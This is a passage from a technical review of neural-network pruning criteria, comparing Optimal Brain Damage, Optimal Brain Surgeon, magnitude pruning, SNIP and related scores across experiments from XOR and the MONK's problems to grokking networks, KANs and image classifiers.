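This comes within 0.01 of the right answer in all four cases. But Hassibi and Stork report that gradient descent could not bring the error back to zero after this deletion, probably because the remaining weights were too far from any such solution. Removing a weight can therefore be a mistake in a particular trained network even when the task can be solved without that weight.

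Hassibi and Stork attribute OBD's mistake to the interactions between weights that it ignores, which were large in this network. Its quadratic assumption may also have contributed, since the neurons are nonlinear. Hassibi and Stork then trained the network from other starting weights. OBS removed a suitable weight every time, while OBD and magnitude pruning did so only sometimes. They do not say how many times they repeated the test, so it gives no error rate for OBD or magnitude pruning.

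XOR is also an unusually severe test because six of the nine weights are essential. Larger networks can often carry the same information through other connections, at least until pruning has removed most of the spare ones.

### MONK's problems and NETtalk

The MONK's problems are three artificial tasks that involve classifying imaginary robots by six attributes, such as head shape and jacket color. Each has a known rule. In the first, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Hassibi and Stork compared networks pruned with OBS with networks that had done better than every other method in an earlier machine-learning competition:

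| Problem | Weights in the competition network | Weights after OBS | Test accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK's 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK's 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK's 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

The follow-up by Hassibi and colleagues gives 16 weights for MONK's 2 instead of 15.

The competition networks were trained with weight decay but never pruned, so these reductions do not show that OBS chooses which weights to remove better than magnitude pruning does. The figure of 58, for instance, is the number of weights in a fully connected network with 17 inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, including biases. The comparison shows that the tasks need few weights, but pruning by a simpler score might have removed just as many, especially if weight decay had already shrunk the unneeded ones.

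Hassibi and Stork also claim that the pruned networks are simple enough for someone to recover the rules that generated the data. They point to an existing extraction method but do not show the extracted rules. For MONK's 3, the accuracy figure suggests that part of the rule would be missing. A robot belongs to that class if

- its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or
- its jacket is green and it is holding a sword.

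The second condition changes the answer for only 12 of the 432 possible robots, those with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. A network that had learned only the first condition would therefore be right on 420 robots, or 97.2%, which is the accuracy in the table. It would need only four weights, with two from inputs, one to the output and one bias.

If this is what the pruned network computes, its connections accurately reflect the network's computation but capture only part of the rule. Pruning probably did not cause the gap, because the unpruned network had the same accuracy. The training data for MONK's 3 also contains some deliberately wrong labels, which makes a condition that rarely matters harder to learn.

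OBS also worked on a network of practical size. Hassibi and Stork tested it on NETtalk, a task in which a network converts written English into speech sounds. The original NETtalk network had 18,000 weights. They started with 5,546, pruned to 2,438, retrained, and pruned again to 1,560. The test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. They did not try another pruning criterion on this network, and part of the reduction from 18,000 weights came from starting with a smaller network.

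### Extracting rules after pruning

*Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) describes how to turn a pruned network into rules. The method groups each hidden neuron's activity into a few distinct values. If pruning has left the neuron with few inputs, one can list the input combinations that produce each value and write them as rules.

If a neuron still has too many inputs, the method treats each of its activity values as an output to predict. It inserts a new hidden layer between the inputs and these outputs, then trains and prunes the resulting small network. It repeats these steps until every hidden neuron has few enough inputs. On data from molecular biology and signal processing, the method produced fairly compact sets of rules that predicted accurately.

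Predictive accuracy is the right test for rules meant to classify new cases, but it is weaker evidence about how the original network worked. Whenever the method splits a neuron, the rules for that neuron describe a newly trained substitute, which may compute the same activity values in a different way.

Setiono, in *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks*, adds a penalty to the loss during training to discourage unneeded connections and keep the other weights from growing too large. Simple criteria are then enough to choose which weights to remove. On the MONK's problems and two other standard tasks, the pruned networks often had fewer connections than earlier work had reported. The size of a pruned network therefore depends on training as well as on the removal criterion, so it is risky to compare criteria using results from different papers.

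### Scores compared on the same task

Hassibi and colleagues compared OBS and OBD on a 64-weight network trained with 1,000 examples to separate two overlapping categories of random points. They retrained the network for 60 epochs after each OBD removal, but relied on OBS's own adjustments to the remaining weights. After the first few removals, OBS had lower training error until 24 weights were gone. They argue that OBD could have fallen behind despite retraining only if it removed the wrong weights. Incomplete retraining may also explain the gap, since they say that training to an exact minimum took too long.

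Test error fell steadily as OBS removed the first 22 weights. Under OBD, it fluctuated and generally rose, which the researchers attribute to retraining that fitted the noise in the training data again. The difference in test error may therefore come more from retraining than from the choice of which weights to remove. The same problem affects their test on a 65-weight network for controlling a photocopier. With 34 weights left, its test error was 0.012 under OBS and 0.023 under OBD, compared with 0.0124 before pruning.

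For a large network that predicted which regions of DNA code for proteins, Tolstrup preferred OBD because it could remove more weights with less computation.

In *Evaluating Pruning Methods*, Thimm and Fiesler (1995) ran about 20,000 simulations on nine data sets, again with high-order perceptrons, but did not include OBD or OBS. Networks pruned with Karnin's score or skeletonization were often at least twice as large as those pruned by magnitude. The method that came closest to magnitude pruning scores each weight by its contribution variance, the variance of the weight times its input over the training data. A connection whose contribution hardly varies acts like a bias, so the method removes it and adds its average contribution to the real bias. In a fully trained linear neuron with half the squared error as the loss, this raises the loss by exactly half the weight's contribution variance.

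Despite this advantage in theory, contribution variance did better than magnitude pruning in only about half of the experiments. Both methods used the same bias correction. On MONK's 2, both left an average of 46 connections over 100 runs, but the smallest network had 40 connections with magnitude pruning and 30 with contribution variance. Thimm and Fiesler conclude that someone who can do many runs should look at the best results as well as the average. The smallest network was not always the most accurate on new data, so they could not say which method was best overall.

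Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, show why size can be a good guide in one layer and a poor one in another. They consider a network with one hidden layer and one linear output neuron, where hidden neurons apply tanh, a smooth step from −1 to 1. For a weight w from input x to a hidden neuron with outgoing weight W, the OBD score is

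s = ½w²W² × average of (1 − tanh²h)²x²

where h is the neuron's sum before the nonlinear step. Suppose the inputs all have the same scale and the trained weights look like independent random numbers. With many training examples, the average is then nearly the same for every weight in the layer. This leaves a score proportional to (wW)². For weights from hidden neurons to the output, a similar argument leaves W², so OBD ranks those by magnitude.

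In the first layer, however, magnitude pruning ignores the outgoing weight W. A weight of 1 into a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.1 has a product of 0.1, while a weight of 0.5 into a neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 has a product of 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.5 first, while OBD removes the weight of 1 first. In this kind of network, |wW| is also the path magnitude of a first-layer weight, so under these assumptions a score computed without data ranks first-layer weights in the same order as OBD.

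Gorodkin and colleagues checked their assumptions on the contiguity problem. The input is a string of ten values, each 1 or −1, and the task is to classify whether the 1s form two or three clumps. They trained a network with 481 weights on 79 of the 792 possible strings. The spread of OBD scores closely matched their prediction, but they did not prune the network or check whether the simplified ranking picked the same weights.

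The assumption that the weights look random probably also becomes less accurate as pruning proceeds. One way to solve the contiguity problem is to count the places where a clump begins, which requires hidden neurons that each compare two neighboring values. If only those connections were left, the weights would follow a regular pattern.

### A known network hidden in a larger one

Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, ensured that a very sparse solution existed before pruning. They built small networks by hand for three tasks: reproducing a single ReLU neuron, classifying points by their distance from a center, and tracing a three-dimensional spiral from one input. They planted each in a randomly initialized network with five layers and a width of 100. They matched each neuron of the small network with the neuron in the large one whose weights were most similar up to a scaling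 factor, and gave that large-network neuron the rescaled target weights. Without rescaling, the planted weights would have been much larger than the random ones around them and therefore trivial to find.

They first pruned in one shot before any training, then trained the surviving weights. Magnitude did about as well as three methods designed for untrained networks:

- SNIP;
- GraSP, which uses second derivatives to estimate how removing a weight would affect later training;
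- SynFlow, whose score is essentially path magnitude.

All the methods found trainable networks for the ReLU and distance tasks when they kept at least 10% of the weights, and so did random pruning. They all failed on the spiral task, and on every task when they kept 1% or less of the weights. At that sparsity, they often removed entire layers.

A chain of positive weights, one per layer, solves the ReLU task, but pruning by the scores did not find a solution that sparse. The task should have been easy, because a randomly chosen chain through five layers has a 1 in 32 chance of having only positive weights.

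Alternating pruning with training helped more than changing the pruning score. In each of ten rounds, Fischer and Burkholz trained the network briefly, pruned it and reset the surviving weights. Magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow then reached much higher sparsity on the distance task and found moderately sparse solutions for the spiral. SynFlow did best and matched the planted network's sparsity on the distance task. GraSP did poorly and removed whole layers in early rounds. Fischer and Burkholz judged success by accuracy, so a network as sparse as the planted one may have used different connections.

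No one-shot or repeated method in this group found a sparse network that worked with its initial weights. The original network was built to contain one, so the failure was due to the methods. But on ordinary tasks, nobody knows whether a better mask exists.

### Pruning after a network has learned modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, much as 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. Small networks trained on this task often memorize the training examples first and start to give correct answers for new pairs much later. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

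Researchers have worked out the algorithm that these networks usually arrive at. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and combines the angles with identities such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

Here ω is 2π/p times a whole number, so adding p to either number makes no difference. The method is called the Fourier algorithm because it breaks a pattern down into waves.

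Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained such a network for p = 67 until it generalized. They then removed the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained it again. This time, accuracy on new pairs rose almost together with accuracy on the training pairs. By epoch 2,000, the retrained network's weights showed the regular waves of the Fourier algorithm, while the original network's weights still looked random.

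Two experiments tested whether part of this benefit came from having smaller or fewer weights. Full networks with initial weights scaled down to the same total size generalized much more slowly. Networks pruned to the same sparsity by SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow did worse than the full network, and some did worse than networks pruned at random.

The masks came from different stages of training, so this result does not establish that magnitude is the better score. The magnitude mask was taken from a network that had already solved the task, whereas the masks for the other scores were computed before training. Minegishi and colleagues show that timing matters even when the score stays the same, since magnitude masks taken before epoch 25,000 did not lead to full generalization and later ones did. A fair comparison would also require computing SNIP and SynFlow scores after the network had generalized.

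Even so, the result is evidence that weight size can identify useful structure once training has formed it. This is more surprising because these networks were trained with AdamW, for which the weight-decay argument for pruning by magnitude does not hold.

In another experiment, they started from a network that had memorized the training pairs and kept all its weights fixed. They then searched for a better mask with edge-popup, a method that trains a score for each weight and keeps the weights with the highest scores. After 2,000 epochs, accuracy on new pairs reached 92%. The memorizing network already contained the connections for a general solution, but the full network did not generalize. Interpreting the surviving connections would therefore give a misleading account of the network before pruning, because pruning had brought out the mechanism they implement.

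### The same algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks that all use the Fourier algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons. For their standard network, they added weight decay to the gradient and passed the sum to Adam. Adam largely removes differences in scale, so even a neuron with a very small gradient gets updates of normal size, which mostly shrink its weights. In a network for p = 31, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up with almost no outgoing weight.

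In the other version, they rescaled the first hidden layer's gradients at every step before passing them to Adam, so that each neuron's gradient kept its direction but had the layer's average length. Decay could then no longer dominate the updates of particular neurons, and the total size of the outgoing weights ended up nearly equal across neurons.

They then pruned the first hidden layer without retraining, removing whole neurons instead of single weights. The magnitude method removed the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. The greedy method worked as follows:

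1. Switch off each remaining neuron in turn and measure the loss on the training pairs.
2. Permanently remove the neuron whose absence raises the loss least.
3. Repeat with the smaller network.

The greedy method thus uses exact removal costs and recomputes them after every removal. For both methods, Sager and colleagues counted the neurons left just before accuracy on new pairs first fell below 95%. The averages over five runs were:

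| Training | Neurons in the layer | Kept by magnitude | Kept by greedy removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard gradients | 2,048 | 143 | 73 |
| Adam, equalized gradients | 2,048 | 1,692 | 171 |
| Adam, standard gradients | 256 | 88 | 70 |
| Adam, equalized gradients | 256 | 215 | 155 |
| AdamW, standard gradients | 256 | 142 | 77 |

In the wider network, equalizing the gradients made the circuit left by magnitude pruning 12 times as large. Sager and colleagues calculated that the circuit left by greedy removal grew only 2.4-fold. Both wide networks started at 99.8% accuracy, so the difference does not come from one starting closer to the 95% limit.

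When all neurons have nearly equal outgoing weights, the size of those weights is a poor guide to which neurons matter. Magnitude pruning then removes important neurons early and has to stop with more than 1,500 neurons left that greedy removal could have removed. Anyone who took the magnitude-pruned network to be the mechanism would conclude that modular addition takes nearly 1,700 neurons, about ten times as many as this network needs.

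The AdamW row shows a similar error after a much more ordinary change in training. Greedy removal left 77 neurons with AdamW and 70 with standard Adam, while magnitude pruning left 142 and 88. Most of the apparent difference in circuit size under magnitude pruning therefore came from the pruning score.

Equalizing the gradients also changed the mechanism. In the wider network, greedy removal kept between 33 and 98 neurons after standard training and between 138 and 229 after equalized training. Greedy removal may not find the smallest circuit, because the best first removal can rule out a better combination later. But the pruned circuits still largely followed the Fourier algorithm. A score for how well a trigonometric formula fits the outputs fell only from 0.66 to 0.55 in the standard network and from 0.90 to 0.81 in the equalized one.

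Rescaling between incoming and outgoing weights is another possible explanation, so Sager and colleagues also multiplied each neuron's outgoing weights by its average activity, which cancels the effect of rescaling. In the 256-neuron network, a measure of how evenly the neurons contributed (1 means all contributed equally) still rose from 0.34 to 0.81 after equalization, so the computation was in fact more spread out. But they removed whole neurons, so the 12-fold figure does not measure how much clutter magnitude pruning of single weights would leave.

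### From function size to attribution in KANs

The same question about size arises in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), where each connection applies a learned function of one variable to its input instead of multiplying it by a single number. Each neuron then adds up the results. Researchers use KANs to look for formulas in scientific data, so they often prune a trained network until it is small enough to write down as a formula. The natural equivalent of weight size is the average absolute output of a connection's function over the training data. *CoxKAN* (2024), which applies KANs to survival analysis, describes the original pruning method, which keeps only the connections whose average exceeds a threshold.

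*KAN 2.0* (2024) replaces this score because it is purely local. A function can have large outputs and still have no effect if the later connections ignore them. The new attribution score starts at the output neuron, which gets a score of 1, and works backwards:

connection's score = score of the neuron it feeds × (E/N)

E is the standard deviation of the connection's output, and N is the standard deviation of the neuron's total. A neuron's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing connections. If nothing later in the network uses a neuron, it and all its incoming connections have a score of zero.

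The paper compares the two scores on networks trained to reproduce known formulas. One is

y = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²

in which all four variables are equally important. The old score rated x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, while attribution rated all four equally. For y = exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²), the trained network had many active connections in its first layer that led nowhere. Attribution gave them low scores and so revealed a simpler network.

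Rescaling can cause the kind of mistake the old score made on the first formula. A network could compute 2(x₃² + x₄²) in its first layer and halve the result before squaring it. This would double the outputs of the connections from x₃ and x₄ without changing the formula. Attribution scores would not change, because doubling every input to a neuron doubles both E and N.

Attribution still does not detect cancellation. In the cancelling network, the three connections have standard deviations of 2, 2 and 5, and the neuron's total has a standard deviation of 5. The scores are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 1, so w₃ correctly ranks highest, but the two useless connections also look fairly important. If their weights were 10 and −10, they would score 2 each, and pruning would remove w₃ first. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) proposes a different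 remedy for KANs, based on Shapley values. A Shapley value averages how much a part contributes when combined with different sets of the other parts. For the cancelling pair, this average includes cases where only one of the two connections is present, so each can still get a nonzero score even though together they contribute nothing.

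## Accuracy comparisons on image classifiers

The correct mask isn't known for larger image classifiers, so researchers compare pruning scores by their effect on loss or accuracy. The result depends heavily on when they measure that effect. Pruning with one score can do far less immediate damage than pruning with another, yet both networks can reach the same accuracy after retraining.

### The original digit experiment

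Le Cun and colleagues tested Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) on a network that read handwritten postal-code digits and printed digits. The network had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 adjustable weights, because many connections shared a weight. They trained it on about 9,300 images and tested it on 3,350.

Removing weights in order of their OBD scores raised the loss significantly less than removing the smallest weights. Random removal did so badly that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The summed OBD scores predicted the loss accurately for about the first 800 removals, then underestimated it. Le Cun and colleagues give two reasons for the underestimate. OBD ignores interactions between weights, which matter more as more weights are removed, and the later removals involve larger weights, for which the quadratic approximation is less accurate.

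Weight sharing may have widened OBD's lead. The curvature for a shared weight sums contributions from every connection that uses it, and here each weight served about 40 connections on average. A small weight used in hundreds of places can matter more than a large one used in a few, but magnitude pruning doesn't account for how often a weight is used.

After retraining, the error on both training and test images stayed almost the same until about 1,500 weights, or 60% of the total, had been removed. Le Cun and colleagues report retrained results for OBD but not for magnitude pruning, so their experiment shows that OBD's choices did less immediate damage, but not whether they led to a better final network.

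They also used the scores to redesign an earlier version of the network, which had 10,000 weights. The scores suggested that large groups of weights could be removed, so they removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on the test images, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

### How magnitude became the standard

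According to Lee and colleagues, magnitude pruning became the de facto standard after Song Han and colleagues used it in 2015 to reach high sparsity without losing accuracy. They list results for LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 431,000 weights and an error of 0.9% before pruning. Han's method removed 91.7% of the weights and had an error of 0.8%, while Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) removed 92% and had an error of 2.7%. The listed methods train and retrain the network differently, so these figures don't show which criterion is better, but they help explain why computing second derivatives, as OBD does, seemed unnecessary.

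In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) cited a 2019 study of sparse networks by Trevor Gale, Erich Elsen and Sara Hooker as evidence that magnitude pruning works extremely well in practice. They then tested whether choosing weights with a criterion that better preserves the loss also gives a better network after retraining.

### Less damage before retraining, similar accuracy after it

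Laurent and colleagues pruned three networks. A fully connected digit classifier with about 260,000 weights lost 98.8% of them. VGG11 and an 18-layer ResNet, which classify the small color photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, each lost 95.6%. The experiment compared four scores:

- magnitude;
- OBD;
- the absolute value of weight times gradient, as in SNIP, but computed after training;
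- OBD with the gradient term put back, again as an absolute value.

They removed the weights in one step or in many, recomputing the scores after each step but not retraining between steps. With 14 steps, VGG11 lost 20% of its remaining weights each time, and with 140 steps it lost 2.2%. They could also add a multiple of the squared weight to any score, which makes the ranking closer to a ranking by magnitude. Finally, they retrained each network for as long as they had originally trained it.

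The table gives the rise in validation error, in percentage points, before and after retraining. Each figure is the five-run average for the best setting tested, so the two figures in a cell can come from different settings.

| Score | Digit classifier | VGG11 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 72.1, then 2.4 | 56.2, then 0.2 | 74.1, then 0.2 |
| OBD | 64.9, then 2.0 | 18.8, then −0.1 | 49.1, then 0.2 |
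| Weight times gradient | 16.4, then 1.9 | 5.9, then −0.3 | 26.8, then 0.1 |
| OBD with gradient term | 15.2, then 1.9 | 5.9, then −0.1 | 21.5, then 0.2 |

Before retraining, the two scores that use the gradient did far better than magnitude. After retraining, the ResNet was equally accurate whichever score was used to prune it, and the differences in the other two networks had shrunk to half a percentage point.

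Even that half point may overstate the benefit. The number of steps and the added penalty do not affect a magnitude ranking, so magnitude had one setting, while each of the other scores had many. Picking the best of many results on the same validation images favors the scores with more settings.

Laurent and colleagues also checked whether the rise in loss predicted the final error across all their runs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.67 for the digit classifier, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the ResNet. Retraining with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay improved some final results but did not strengthen the correlation. Feng and colleagues later found a similarly weak link in deep networks when they removed whole filters.

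The weights to remove still need to be chosen by some criterion. When Laurent and colleagues removed weights at random, the digit classifier had an error of 47% after retraining, and neither photograph classifier did better than chance.

### Step size, interactions and retraining

The advantage before retraining came largely from pruning in small steps, which keep derivative-based scores accurate. Going from one step to 140 drastically reduced the damage from pruning with any of the three loss-based scores. Even with 140 steps, the first step removes more than 200,000 weights from VGG11. Laurent and colleagues suggest that this is why penalizing the removal of large weights helped more in VGG11 than in the much smaller digit classifier.

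How the removals are spread across steps also matters. If each step removes the same number of weights, the last steps remove a very large share of the weights that are left. Removing the same share of the remaining weights at each step avoids this, and reached the same loss in roughly a tenth as many steps.

Recomputing the gradient also recovers interactions that a diagonal Hessian leaves out. Suppose training has converged and the loss is quadratic. Removing weight i changes the gradient for weight j from zero to −Hᵢⱼwᵢ. The gradient term for then removing weight j is

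−wⱼ × (−Hᵢⱼwᵢ) = wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ

which is exactly the interaction between the two weights. OBD assumes a zero gradient at every step, so it misses this term even when its curvatures are up to date. In the cancelling network, removing w₁ changes the gradient for w₂ from 0 to −2. The gradient term is then −4 and the curvature term is 2, which correctly predicts that removing w₂ lowers the loss by 2. Laurent and colleagues rank weights by the absolute value of this prediction, however, so w₂ would still score 2 and look costly to remove.

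Retraining removes the advantage. The difference in training loss between magnitude and the best loss-based score was gone after one epoch, out of 300 for VGG11 and 200 for the ResNet.

Networks that reach equal accuracy after retraining may differ in how faithful their surviving mechanisms are to the original. Magnitude pruning left the ResNet with an error of about 79%, close to the 90% expected from guessing, so retraining had to rebuild most of what the network could do. Pruning VGG11 by weight times gradient lowered accuracy by only 5.9 percentage points, which implies that much more of the original computation still worked.

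### When many weights go at once

*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (Evci, 2018) shows that exact measurements of how removing each weight changes the loss can be a very poor guide to removing a group of weights. Evci trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and regularly measured how removing each of the 200 weights in its first layer changed the loss. Throughout training, removing any one of about 35% of these weights lowered the loss.

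Removing, at the same time, the two weights whose individual removal gave the lowest loss also lowered the loss throughout training. Removing the top ten by the same measure lowered it at first, but after about 1,000 training steps it raised the loss, sometimes by more than removing ten random weights did. Evci had measured the effect of each individual removal directly, so the increase must have come from interactions between the weights, not from errors in a Taylor approximation.

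Removing several weights together can raise the loss even when removing any one of them alone would lower it. Suppose a prediction is 1 too high and three weights each add 1 to it. If the loss is half the squared error, removing any one of these weights lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, but removing all three makes the prediction 2 too low and raises the loss to 2.

Evci tried to capture interactions by adding up a whole row of the Hessian for each weight:

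wᵢ × Σⱼ Hᵢⱼwⱼ

In the cancelling network this gives 0, 0 and 25, so it correctly marks w₁ and w₂ for removal. But the sum includes interactions with every other weight, even those that pruning will keep. In the digit network, scores based on Taylor approximations worked fairly well early in training and poorly towards the end, with occasional sharp increases in loss.

Taking absolute values improved all these scores. Evci suggests that a weight whose removal barely changes the loss in either direction also tends to interact weakly with other weights. Magnitude still did best when he removed 160 of the 200 weights at once, and its results were the most stable during training. Magnitude was also about 1,500 times faster to compute than the first-order score.

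These results fit those of Laurent and colleagues if which score does better depends on how many weights are removed at once. Loss-based scores do less damage than magnitude when pruning in small steps and recomputing the scores at each step, but they can do more when many weights are removed using a single ranking. Evci tested this on one small layer, so the number of weights at which magnitude starts to do better could be very different in a larger network.

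### Combining size and curvature

Le Cun and colleagues compared magnitude and saliency on one network in 1990, and Berman and colleagues have since made the comparison on four combinations of network and data. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and a vision transformer with about 540,000 weights, each separately on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. For each seed, they used every score to prune the same trained network, removing 10% of its original weights at a time without retraining.

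Their basic score, which combines a weight's size with its Fisher entry, ranks weights in the same order as OBD. The table gives the average share of accuracy kept in all four cases, this time corrected for guessing, so 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means that no accuracy is lost until the last weight is removed.

| Score | Fully connected, digits | Fully connected, photographs | Transformer, digits | Transformer, photographs |
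|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.896 | 0.542 | 0.738 | 0.633 |
| Fisher entry alone | 0.714 | 0.543 | 0.517 | 0.412 |
| Size and Fisher entry, computed once | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Size and Fisher entry, recomputed at each step | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.850 | 0.762 |

Scores combining weight size and curvature beat magnitude pruning in all four cases when they were recomputed at each step. When computed only once, they lost on the easiest task, where magnitude pruning kept 97% of the original accuracy at 70% sparsity and left little room for improvement. The gap was largest in the fully connected network for photographs, where magnitude pruning halved the original accuracy at 60% sparsity, while the combined scores kept 97% of it.

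OBD and the Fisher pruning of Theis and colleagues both include the weight's size in their criteria, so only the last two rows test OBD's ranking. Berman and colleagues conclude that the standard second-order criterion is actively harmful, but they use that name for the Fisher entry alone.

One of their more elaborate scores shrinks all the weights towards zero together and averages the Fisher entries along the way. Pruning with it gave an accuracy of 0.922 on the fully connected digit network, slightly above the recomputed combination. On the transformer it fell behind, with 0.819 on digits and 0.725 on photographs. They attribute this to attention, which sets how much each part of an image affects the others. Shrinking every weight makes attention nearly uniform, so the Fisher entries describe a network very different from the one being pruned.

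Two features of the experiment probably favored the combined scores. Berman and colleagues trained with Adam and list no weight decay. Weight decay would have helped the magnitude criterion by shrinking many unimportant weights. They also deliberately skipped retraining, because accuracy after retraining depends on both the quality of the ranking and the network's ability to relearn. Skipping it is the right choice for judging which weights the trained network relies on, but the results of Laurent and colleagues suggest that retraining would remove much of the gap in final accuracy.

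### SNIP's results and a repeat of them

SNIP prunes before training, so only the surviving weights need training. Lee and colleagues tested it on LeNet-300-100, a fully connected digit classifier whose error is 1.7% without pruning. The error was 1.6% at 95% sparsity and 2.4% at 98%. On LeNet-5, the error was 0.8% at 98% sparsity and 1.1% at 99%.

They also pruned 12 other networks, including recurrent ones that process a digit image row by row, to sparsities between 90% and 97%. The change in error ranged from a fall of 0.31 percentage points to a rise of 0.87, and four of the networks improved. Pruning before training therefore appeared to cause almost no loss of accuracy.

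*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) repeated five of the CIFAR-10 experiments and found larger drops in accuracy. Each pair of numbers in the table is the accuracy without pruning, then with SNIP. The last three networks are wide ResNets, which have more filters per layer than usual.

| Network | Sparsity | Original experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
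| VGG with one fully connected layer fewer | 97% | 91.7%, then 92.0% | 93.6%, then 92.1% |
| VGG | 95% | 93.2%, then 92.9% | 93.5%, then 92.3% |
| WRN-16-8 | 95% | 93.8%, then 93.4% | 95.2%, then 93.4% |
| WRN-16-10 | 95% | 94.1%, then 93.6% | 95.4%, then 93.9% |
| WRN-22-8 | 95% | 93.9%, then 94.1% | 95.6%, then 94.3% |

Frankle and colleagues report nearly the same accuracies with SNIP as Lee and colleagues, but different accuracies for the unpruned networks, and conclude that Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs poorly. In every case, SNIP lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points relative to the better-trained unpruned networks. The drop was much larger for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 76.2% to 71.2% at 80% sparsity and to 65.7% at 90%.

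Frankle and colleagues also compared SNIP with magnitude pruning after training, using one round of pruning followed by full retraining. In VGG-16, SNIP kept full accuracy up to 59% sparsity, and magnitude pruning after training kept it up to 93.1%. In ResNet-18 on a smaller version of ImageNet, the limits were 89.3% for SNIP and 96.5% for magnitude pruning. Random pruning before training kept full accuracy only up to 20% sparsity in both networks.

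This comparison favors magnitude pruning partly because it can use information from all of training. When applied before training, magnitude pruning was about as accurate as SNIP and the path-based score SynFlow. Each of the three was the most accurate on some networks, with magnitude best on ResNet-20.

### Shuffling the mask

That result is surprising for magnitude, because an untrained network's weights are random. Frankle and colleagues shuffled each mask within its layers to investigate what the scores had identified. If SNIP keeps 300 of the 1,000 connections in a layer, the shuffled mask also keeps 300, chosen at random. The researchers then trained the network as usual.

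Randomly shuffling which connections were kept within each layer did not reduce accuracy for SNIP, SynFlow, magnitude or the second-derivative method GraSP, and in some cases increased it. The scores were therefore useful for deciding how many connections to keep in each layer, but they had not found particular connections that the network needed for training.

Magnitude pruning removes a different share of each layer because the layers' starting weights differ in size. The networks used a common scheme that gives smaller random weights to layers whose neurons have more inputs. If one layer has 100 inputs per neuron and another has 400, the standard deviations of their weights are about 0.14 and 0.07. A single threshold of 0.1 then keeps about 48% of the connections in the first layer and 16% in the second. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same standard deviation, magnitude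 pruning removed equal shares from all layers and did no better than random pruning, a problem SNIP did not have.

They also kept the masks but replaced the starting weights with new random ones before training. This made no difference to accuracy, although SNIP had computed its scores from the old weights. Keeping the lowest-scoring connections instead of the highest made magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow less accurate. This fits the same explanation, since reversing a ranking across the whole network also changes how many connections each layer keeps. GraSP was equally accurate when reversed, which casts doubt on its premise that high-scoring and low-scoring connections have opposite effects on training.

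*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) found that the distribution of surviving weights in each layer hardly changed after reinitializing or shuffling, for any of the four methods. This is consistent with the unchanged accuracy, but it does not establish that the distribution is what matters for training.

Within a layer, SynFlow's scores can choose which weights to remove worse than chance would. Once pruning removes a neuron's outgoing connection, its incoming connections lie on fewer paths, so they score lower and are more likely to be removed next, which can eliminate the entire neuron. At the highest sparsity at which magnitude pruning after training kept full accuracy, SynFlow had removed 31% of the neurons in ResNet-20 and 69% in ResNet-18. Shuffling which weights were removed within each layer cut these figures to 1% and 3.5%.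 At still higher sparsity, shuffling also improved accuracy in both networks.

### Structure that accuracy does not require

Unchanged accuracy after shuffling does not mean that SNIP chooses connections at random within a layer. Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, work out which connections it favors. A graphon is a function that gives the probability of a connection between any two positions in a very large network. They study a network with one hidden layer and a single training example. Apart from a factor common to all connections, the SNIP score for the weight θ from input i to neuron j is

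|xᵢ| × |aⱼσ′(hⱼ)| × |θᵢⱼ|

Here x is the input, a is the neuron's outgoing weight, h is its summed input and σ′ is the slope of its activation function at h. A connection scores highly if its input is large, its neuron strongly affects the output and its starting weight is large. Magnitude pruning uses only the size of the starting weight.

Pham and colleagues prove that, as layers grow wider, SNIP's mask approaches a fixed pattern in which the chance of survival depends on the first two factors. With a magnitude mask, the chance of survival becomes the same everywhere. Within a layer, magnitude pruning before training is therefore no different from random pruning on a large scale.

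If the starting weights follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is 1.28, a connection whose first two factors multiply to 1 survives 20% of the time. If the factors multiply to 2, the weight's magnitude has to exceed only 0.64, and the chance of survival rises to 52%. If they multiply to 0.5, the chance falls to 1%. Pham and colleagues checked the predicted pattern by averaging masks from 100 random networks at 20% density. By a width of 2,000, the averages looked the same as the prediction.

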